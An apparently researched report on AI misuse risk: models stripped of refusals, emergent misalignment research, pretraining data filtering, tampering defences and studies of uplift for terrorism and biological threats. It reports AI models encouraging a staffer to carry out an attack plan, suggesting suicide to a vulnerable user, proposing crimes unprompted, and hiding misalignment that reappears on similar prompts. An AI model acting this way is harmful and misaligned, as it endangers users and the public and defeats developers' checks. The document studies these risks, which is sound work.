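The live demonstrations gave lawmakers good evidence that the models will answer harmful requests, but poor evidence that the answers are correct. A fluent plan can contain errors that lawmakers can't spot, and neither NCITE nor the committee reported having experts check the answers. The sessions also left a misleading impression of where the models come from. People download them from ordinary public websites, as NPR points out, but Representative Andy Ogles spoke of a "black market".

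### Obeying a harmful user and volunteering harm

At the September session, a congressional staffer got an attack plan from a model stripped of its refusals, then asked whether to carry it out. The reply was "Yes, you should." Sam Hunter, who helps lead NCITE's work on AI, told NPR that he worries more about this kind of encouragement than about the information, especially for someone who has few people to talk to.

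The model may have given the reply because it was going along with a user who had spent the conversation planning an attack. Or it may tend to recommend harm, in which case it might also do so to someone who had asked for nothing harmful. One exchange isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. A better test is to ask the model ordinary questions and see whether it still recommends harm.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tested the company's helpful-only version of GPT-4o with 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how to make money quickly. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. By this measure, 7% of the model's answers were misaligned. These answers were concentrated in a few areas, and the researchers found no general malice.

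Judging by its answers, a model can therefore obey nearly any request without having a broader tendency to cause harm. But 7% isn't negligible, and in one of the failures the model suggested suicide to a vulnerable user. Safety training teaches a model to respond carefully to people in distress as well as to refuse criminals, so leaving it out can hurt users who have no bad intentions. A stripped model may also differ from a helpful-only one, because someone altered it after training.

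### Emergent misalignment

Training a model to write insecure code can also lead it to volunteer harmful content. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. None of the examples concerned violence, politics or human worth, but the trained model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

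They also ran a control that narrowed down the cause. They kept the flawed code but presented it as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). Both models learned to write insecure code, so learning to do so could not have been the cause. The examples differed in what they implied about the assistant, which was sabotaging its users in one set and helping a teacher in the other.

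#### How far the effect extends

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and wrote a correct, a subtly wrong and an obviously wrong answer to each. Training GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned, but training it on the correct answers did not. For instance, after training on bad advice about car maintenance, the model suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

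The same training on bad advice had about the same effect on the helpful-only version, which had not learned to refuse. This supports treating obeying harmful requests and volunteering harm as separate problems. The two are less clearly separate in reinforcement learning, where rewarding wrong answers produced more misalignment in the helpful-only o3-mini than in the ordinary version.

Most of these experiments used training data that another AI model had written for the purpose. When Wang and colleagues used text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if training had made the model slightly incoherent or the model was already slightly misaligned beforehand. In another test, a model that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks became more deceptive, but not broadly malicious. A business that trains a model on its own flawed records therefore faces some risk, but less than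 the experiments with AI-written data might suggest.

#### Why a narrow lesson spreads

The leading explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and training on bad examples makes it act like a bad one. Wang and colleagues looked for such characters with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into components, many of which match a recognisable concept. Out of 2.1 million components, they picked 1,000 that became more active after the harmful training, and found the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest matched a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the altered models. Some of the reasoning models referred to a "bad boy persona" in their chains of thought.

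*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested whether the character exists before the harmful training. It found a small set of directions in the untouched model that four unrelated subjects shared. Blocking those directions throughout the training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model without harmful training raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. Together, the two results are strong evidence that the training activates something already present.

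In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of the characters by searching a million web documents for text that activated the relevant components in four open-weight models. They found recurring stories about villains and domination. Strengthening a single component produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. Training on the stories themselves did not reliably make a model misaligned, but training on questions and answers based on them did. The effect evidently depends on examples in which the assistant itself behaves badly.

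Research offers a possible explanation for why a model trained on bad car advice doesn't learn to give bad advice only about cars. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), researchers found in 2025 that different harmful datasets push a model in nearly the same internal direction. Soligo and colleagues then argued in 2026 that training produces a broad change, where the model acts like a bad character in general, more easily than a narrow one, where it does so only when the subject is cars.

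#### Whether developers can reverse it

In OpenAI's experiments, training on 200 harmless examples was enough to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code. That would make the problem easy to correct, provided that someone notices it. But according to *Knowingly Wrong*, Dubiński and colleagues reported in 2026 that later harmless training hid the misalignment from general tests, and that it returned when a request resembled the original harmful examples. A developer who suspects contaminated data should therefore test the model on requests similar to that data as well as on standard questions.

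### Removing hazardous material from training data

Refusals leave dangerous knowledge in the weights, so an alternative is to keep the model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They searched the training documents for terms associated with dangerous biology and kept the documents with fewer than two of them, which were more than 90% of the total. In the full system, a classifier then decided which of the rest to remove. The classifier accounted for less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

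The researchers tested the models on harmless questions that stand in for knowledge of biological threats. Multiple-choice tests can be misleading, since always choosing the longest answer in the original set gave a score of 46%. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could guess and, in a second test, prevented the models from comparing the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second test and lost no measurable ability in other subjects.

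Filtering held up much better against tampering than earlier safeguards. When the researchers tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge, the models still resisted after 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The best safeguards added after pretraining failed more than ten times sooner. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and they expect finding suitable expert text to be a bigger obstacle than the computing.

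The filtered models could still use dangerous information if the prompt contained it. This is a limited weakness, because someone who can supply the right passage could usually read it without the model. Combining filtering with a second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful subjects, prevented the models from using such information, but no combination of defences withstood every attack in the study. Adding deliberately false documents about biological threats gave no clear benefit over filtering and often increased the models' scores.

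#### Larger models and finer filters

A method that works on a small model may fail on a larger one that can fill the gaps by reasoning. Rathi and Radford found the opposite trend in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, and removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. They measured the effect as

slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model ÷ computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well.

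For their largest model, the slowdown was about 7,000, compared with about 30 when they removed whole documents. This means the filtered model knew only as much medicine as an unfiltered one trained with about a seven-thousandth of the computing. It scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. The slowdown grew with model size, but leading models are hundreds of times larger than the largest one tested, so the trend may not continue at that scale.

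Researchers had also worried that a model needs to understand a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford's filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered ones did. But in studies of toxic language, removing it from training sometimes made models easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the first concerns knowledge and the second concerns tendencies. Exact facts about a pathogen appear in few documents, so a developer can remove them. Rudeness, or willingness to go along with a harmful request, doesn't depend on any particular fact. If they are right, filtering can limit what an obedient model can tell a user who intends harm, but won't prevent a model from producing harmful content unprompted.

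#### The cost to legitimate users

A filter on training data is no better than a refusal at distinguishing a poisoner from a toxicologist, and it permanently withholds the knowledge from both. For models that run on a company's servers, O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users access to a separate library of the missing material. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes confining the knowledge to one part of the model, so that a developer could release a version without that part and keep the full version for vetted researchers. Its experiments used very small models and removed harmless knowledge, such as Spanish, so the idea is at an early stage.

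Developers of specialised biology models have accepted this trade-off. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, left out training data on viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants, and those of ESM3-open left out many viral proteins. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), further training has since improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities. Nobody trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it is hard to say how much protection the filter provided.

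#### Moonshot's cut to hacking ability

The Chinese company Moonshot applied the idea to a leading open-weight model in October 2026. It removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) links to growing fears about AI-powered hacking. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

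| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still solved far more tasks than its predecessor, because the cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points).

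Filtering worked much less well here than in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, probably for two reasons. K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training, so filtering could not remove what K3 had already learned. Hacking also depends heavily on general programming skill. Finding and fixing a flaw takes most of the knowledge needed to exploit one, and no developer would remove programming skill from a coding model.

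The cut also has limited effect on what attackers can obtain, since they can use DeepSeek's model, which scored higher. Moonshot gave up some performance that its competitors kept. Filtering would protect the public more if the main open-weight developers all did it.

### Training meant to resist tampering

Some researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove, usually by simulating attacks during safety training. Their papers often report that a model resists thousands of steps of harmful training. But according to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, the defences lasted a few hundred steps at most when independent teams tested them.

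Hossain and colleagues set up a common test for 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of tampering. They scored harmful answers from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, the rubric McGill's audit also used, and counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general ability. This condition matters because tampering can damage a model so badly that it complies with every request but no longer has the knowledge to answer.

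For all 21 models, at least one kind of tampering produced a harmfulness score above 0.74 while preserving most of the model's ability. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 with special defences against tampering or harmful use. These are worst-case scores, because the researchers tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack and reported the most harmful result. That is the right standard for a published model, since a determined person can try many settings and needs only one success to share the result with everyone else.

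The test provides little evidence about filtering, because it examined refusals rather than missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' results on filtering are more encouraging. A model that has lost its refusals is still limited by its capabilities.

### The case for open weights

Most of the research in this section depended on open weights. Vetter and colleagues needed access to the internals of four models to trace where misaligned characters come from, and Hossain and colleagues needed models to test defences on to expose the weak ones. OpenAI could study GPT-4o because it owns the model, but outsiders could not have checked the work in the same detail. Open models also let hospitals, companies and governments use AI without sending their data to another company.

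Models without refusals have legitimate uses. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that they help with cybersecurity research and with catching criminals, and Hunter said police could use them to simulate attacks. A developer of software for removing refusals told NPR that a few companies now decide which questions AI may answer, and that if only powerful organisations have unrestricted models, they may keep that advantage permanently.

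That argument has some force against refusals on politics, sex or offensive language, where reasonable people disagree about what a model should say. It is much weaker against refusals to help with biological weapons, because those refusals protect people who never chose to use the model. Vetted access can meet many professional needs, though the provider still decides who qualifies.

Open release also means that a developer can't shut a model down once people have downloaded it. Anthropic switched off Fable 5, a closed model, within hours in June 2026, but Moonshot could not do the same for downloaded copies of Kimi K3. K3's own safeguards were already weak, and British and American government testers found in July that these didn't stop the model from attempting to develop exploits. Hosting sites can take down models whose refusals have been removed, but they can't delete the copies that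 people have saved.

The risk of releasing weights therefore depends mainly on what a model can do without refusals. If its dangerous abilities are modest, the benefits of openness can easily outweigh the risk. Tech Against Terrorism wants developers of more capable models to try removing the refusals before release and to publish the results. If the attempt succeeds and the model's abilities are dangerous, the organization recommends a controlled release or no release.

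## How much a model's answers help someone who wants to do harm

A failed refusal does damage only if the answer takes someone further than other sources would have. Researchers call this difference uplift. For a person already planning an attack, the risk that a model adds is roughly

added risk = f × (w − v) × D,

where f is the chance that the safeguards fail, w is the chance that the attack succeeds with the model's help, v is the chance that it succeeds without it, and D is the harm it would do. If the model's help makes no difference, w equals v and the added risk is zero, however often refusals fail. If D is very large, even a small uplift matters.

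Attack success rates estimate only f. To estimate w − v, researchers need a comparison with people who don't have the model.

### The objection that the information is already public

Critics of strict refusals point out that most of a model's knowledge comes from public text. They argue that refusals inconvenience legitimate users and stop nobody, because anyone who is refused can use a search engine. This argument is strong when the request is for an isolated fact, such as which household chemicals are dangerous to mix.

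This objection is weaker for a whole project. Someone working from search results has to know what to look for, decide which of several conflicting accounts to believe, and adapt the information to their budget and skills. A model can do much of that work and then answer follow-up questions. GAO found that AI platforms assembled known information into attack plans within hours. Tech Against Terrorism adds that the objection assumes a single decisive disclosure. Over a long conversation, a model may instead help by correcting a misunderstanding, resolving a doubt or treating the project as serious when nobody else does. These effects are plausible but hard to measure.

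#### Comparing answers with a web search

Tech Against Terrorism designed its pilot to account for the objection that the information a model gives is already public. For each request, it had software run the equivalent web searches and collect what a competent person could find in a comparable time. It then graded how much further the model's answer went than the search results. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, it also assessed the answer's accuracy, because a confident but wrong answer doesn't help someone do harm.

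Across those subjects and explosives, 15 of the 27 models exceeded the web-search baseline at least once. Nine gave technically accurate material detailed enough to act on.

The public-information objection therefore fails for some answers, but the count of 15 doesn't show how common such answers are. If a model answered 20 such requests and each answer had a 4% chance of exceeding the baseline, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 56% (1 − 0.96^20), which matches the share of 15 in 27. A poor automated search would also make the models look more useful than they are.

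### Planning on paper

UK AISI asked non-experts to write a protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for recovering a virus from genetic material. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used leading AI models as for those who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 4.7 times the odds doesn't mean 4.7 times as many successes. With that ratio, about 34% of the AI users would have succeeded if 10% of the internet users had, and about 82% if 50% of the internet users had.

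The institute scores the feasibility of AI-written protocols on a 10-point scale, where a score below five means an essential component is missing. It confirmed in a laboratory that selected protocols could work. This supports the scoring, but it doesn't show that the novices could have carried out the instructions themselves.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a similar advantage across eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with AI also beat experts working without it. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give.

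Nearly 90% of the participants said they had little difficulty getting information that could be used for harm, despite the models' safeguards. But they were working on problems set for a study, which a model has less reason to refuse than a request that mentions an attack.

### Working in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this advantage carries over to physical work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or only the internet (76 people). Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence.

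The participants received safety training but no scientific instruction, and had to work out which materials they needed. The AI models ran without their safety classifiers, so any lack of uplift can't be due to classifiers blocking answers.

The main measure was whether people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The difference was not statistically significant.

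Other measures gave some sign of a benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). The AI group also reached that goal about six days sooner. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A combined analysis, which the researchers designed after seeing how few people finished, estimated about a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task. Its 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling.

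#### Why the two results can both be true

UK AISI measured whether people could write a workable plan, while Hong and colleagues measured whether they could carry out the laboratory work. That work also takes skills that are hard to learn from text, such as keeping cells uncontaminated and judging by eye whether they are healthy. Both the AI group and the internet group named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Novices also struggle to notice when a model is wrong, and the AI group's belief that the models were helping declined over the study. The internet group had eight weeks and unlimited attempts, which may have given it time to make up for weaker initial plans.

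Statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect, explains part of the difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of finishing. Its result is therefore weak evidence that AI gives no help.

The result is better evidence against a large effect. If AI had multiplied the odds of completing the core tasks by 4.7, about 25% of the AI group, or 19 people, would have finished them, but only four did. Low statistical power alone can't explain that gap, so most of the advantage in planning probably did not carry over to finished laboratory work.

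Specialists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) had predicted higher completion rates, 12% without AI and 27% with it. In a post by one of the trial's senior authors, the AI evaluation group METR (2026) reports that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

### Why newer models may help more

The AI group used models from mid-2025, and some of its failures now seem due more to the models' mistakes than to the participants' clumsiness. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, describe how the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND reanalyzed the participants' conversations and notebooks. The reanalysis focused on the DNA task, in which participants had to choose materials and a method on a computer before doing anything by hand.

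The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them completed the task, which suggested that the rest had failed at the physical work. But many had requested several materials, only some of which were right. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, so the success rate at the physical stage may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). The true rate may be lower, since people who chose wrongly might also have failed at the physical work.

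Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift, but no one has run one yet. Progress also varies between releases. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes OpenAI's newest model as highly capable in biology but not distinctly better than earlier models.

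Inexperience may also be a weaker barrier to misuse than people assume. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. Hong and colleagues' results partly support this. More than half of the novices who had only the internet learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a teacher, but very few completed the whole core sequence.

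METR recommends a large trial about every six months, because companies release models faster than researchers can run trials. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as a leading set of biology test questions. It tested only whether a novice could learn laboratory work with AI. Testing whether AI helps teams of experts develop new weapons is much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success is difficult to define.

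A large uplift in a laboratory trial would raise the risk of an attack by a smaller factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

### A larger trial of attack planning

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of planning. Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights had 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios. One group used a search engine, another an unreleased AI model, and a third wrote a plan with the search engine and revised it with the model the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

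Only the radiological plans met the researchers' strict standard for "material" uplift. To meet it, the model had to improve a score by a statistically significant amount, and by at least a tenth of the scale, both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised one.

The experts also rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 69% of the chemical cases and 19% of the biological ones, but the plans in neither subject were materially better than those people made with a search engine. A test that counted harmful answers would have recorded many serious failures in chemistry, so a high attack success rate can overstate the danger.

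Amazon's study and UK AISI's measured different things, so their biological results don't necessarily conflict. UK AISI asked for one laboratory protocol, while Amazon's participants had to plan everything from getting materials to avoiding the police. A model could improve one part without improving the whole plan enough to pass Amazon's standard. The models and participants also differed.

Amazon was testing its own model. Nobody carried out the plans, so the scores are expert guesses about what would have happened. After the unfavourable result, the company trained the model against the radiological requests and updated its filters. In a second test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

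### Recorded plots and attacks

By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism had recorded more than 30 real plots and attacks in which the perpetrator used AI as an operational assistant. These cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. The death count includes any people who would have died even if the attackers had not had AI.

A chat log can prove that an attacker asked a model for help and got it. To establish uplift, investigators also need to know whether the attacker used the answer and could have found it elsewhere. They can't rerun the attack without AI, so they usually have to infer how much the model helped from what the attacker already knew and what the plan required.

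In December 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail at Windsor Castle with a crossbow, and a court later convicted him of treason. He had discussed his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth with Sarai, a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend. Chail needed little, if any, technical information from an AI model to use a crossbow, so if Sarai contributed, it was more likely by making the plan seem acceptable. A comparison with web searches would not measure this kind of influence. Neither would the formula for added risk, because it assumes that the person has already decided to attack.

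Counts of cases can overstate or understate AI's role in attacks. *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) describes a steep rise, but AI use was also growing in the general population, so more attackers would have used it even if it made no difference to them. Counts can also miss cases, because court cases reflect conduct from months or years earlier, and someone who runs a model stripped of its safeguards at home leaves no record with a provider.

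People who misuse AI are also not always novices. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) summarises five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September, in which scientists used Claude for biology research the company considered risky. Trials with novices reveal little about how much a model helps such users, who already have the practical skills that most of Hong and colleagues' participants needed but lacked.

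### Efficiency or transformation

Many terrorism researchers doubt that AI changes much. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, accept that it makes propaganda and research on targets faster and cheaper, but find little evidence that it gives terrorists new abilities. Terrorists could already study a target from a laptop, and a model that invents facts can mislead them.

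Glazzard and colleagues base their argument largely on history. Terrorists tend to choose attack methods that are cheap, simple and reliable. Al-Qaeda invested heavily in chemical, biological and radiological weapons but has yet to demonstrate a serious capability. Researchers can't confidently attribute any destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation, despite political leaders' warnings of such attacks. Meanwhile, attackers used knives and vehicles. Glazzard and colleagues add that money and attention spent on hypothetical AI attacks can't go to other counterterrorism work.

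CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* likewise expects AI's effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Broekaert and Clarke conclude that AI makes the worst scenarios more severe but adds only moderately to more likely ones, such as propaganda and operational planning. They caution that small gains in efficiency can add up to large effects over time.

Tech Against Terrorism agrees with the sceptics that terrorists prefer cheap and simple tools, but argues that a model stripped of its refusals should therefore appeal to them. Such a model, run on a private computer, costs little, is easy to use and adapt, and has no provider that could notice a plot or withdraw access.

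The sceptics' account fits the known cases better than a claim of transformation does, because those cases mostly involve familiar kinds of attack. It is less reliable as a forecast for biological weapons, where it depends on the work being difficult. The reanalysis of Hong and colleagues' trial suggests that part of that difficulty came from errors that newer models no longer make.
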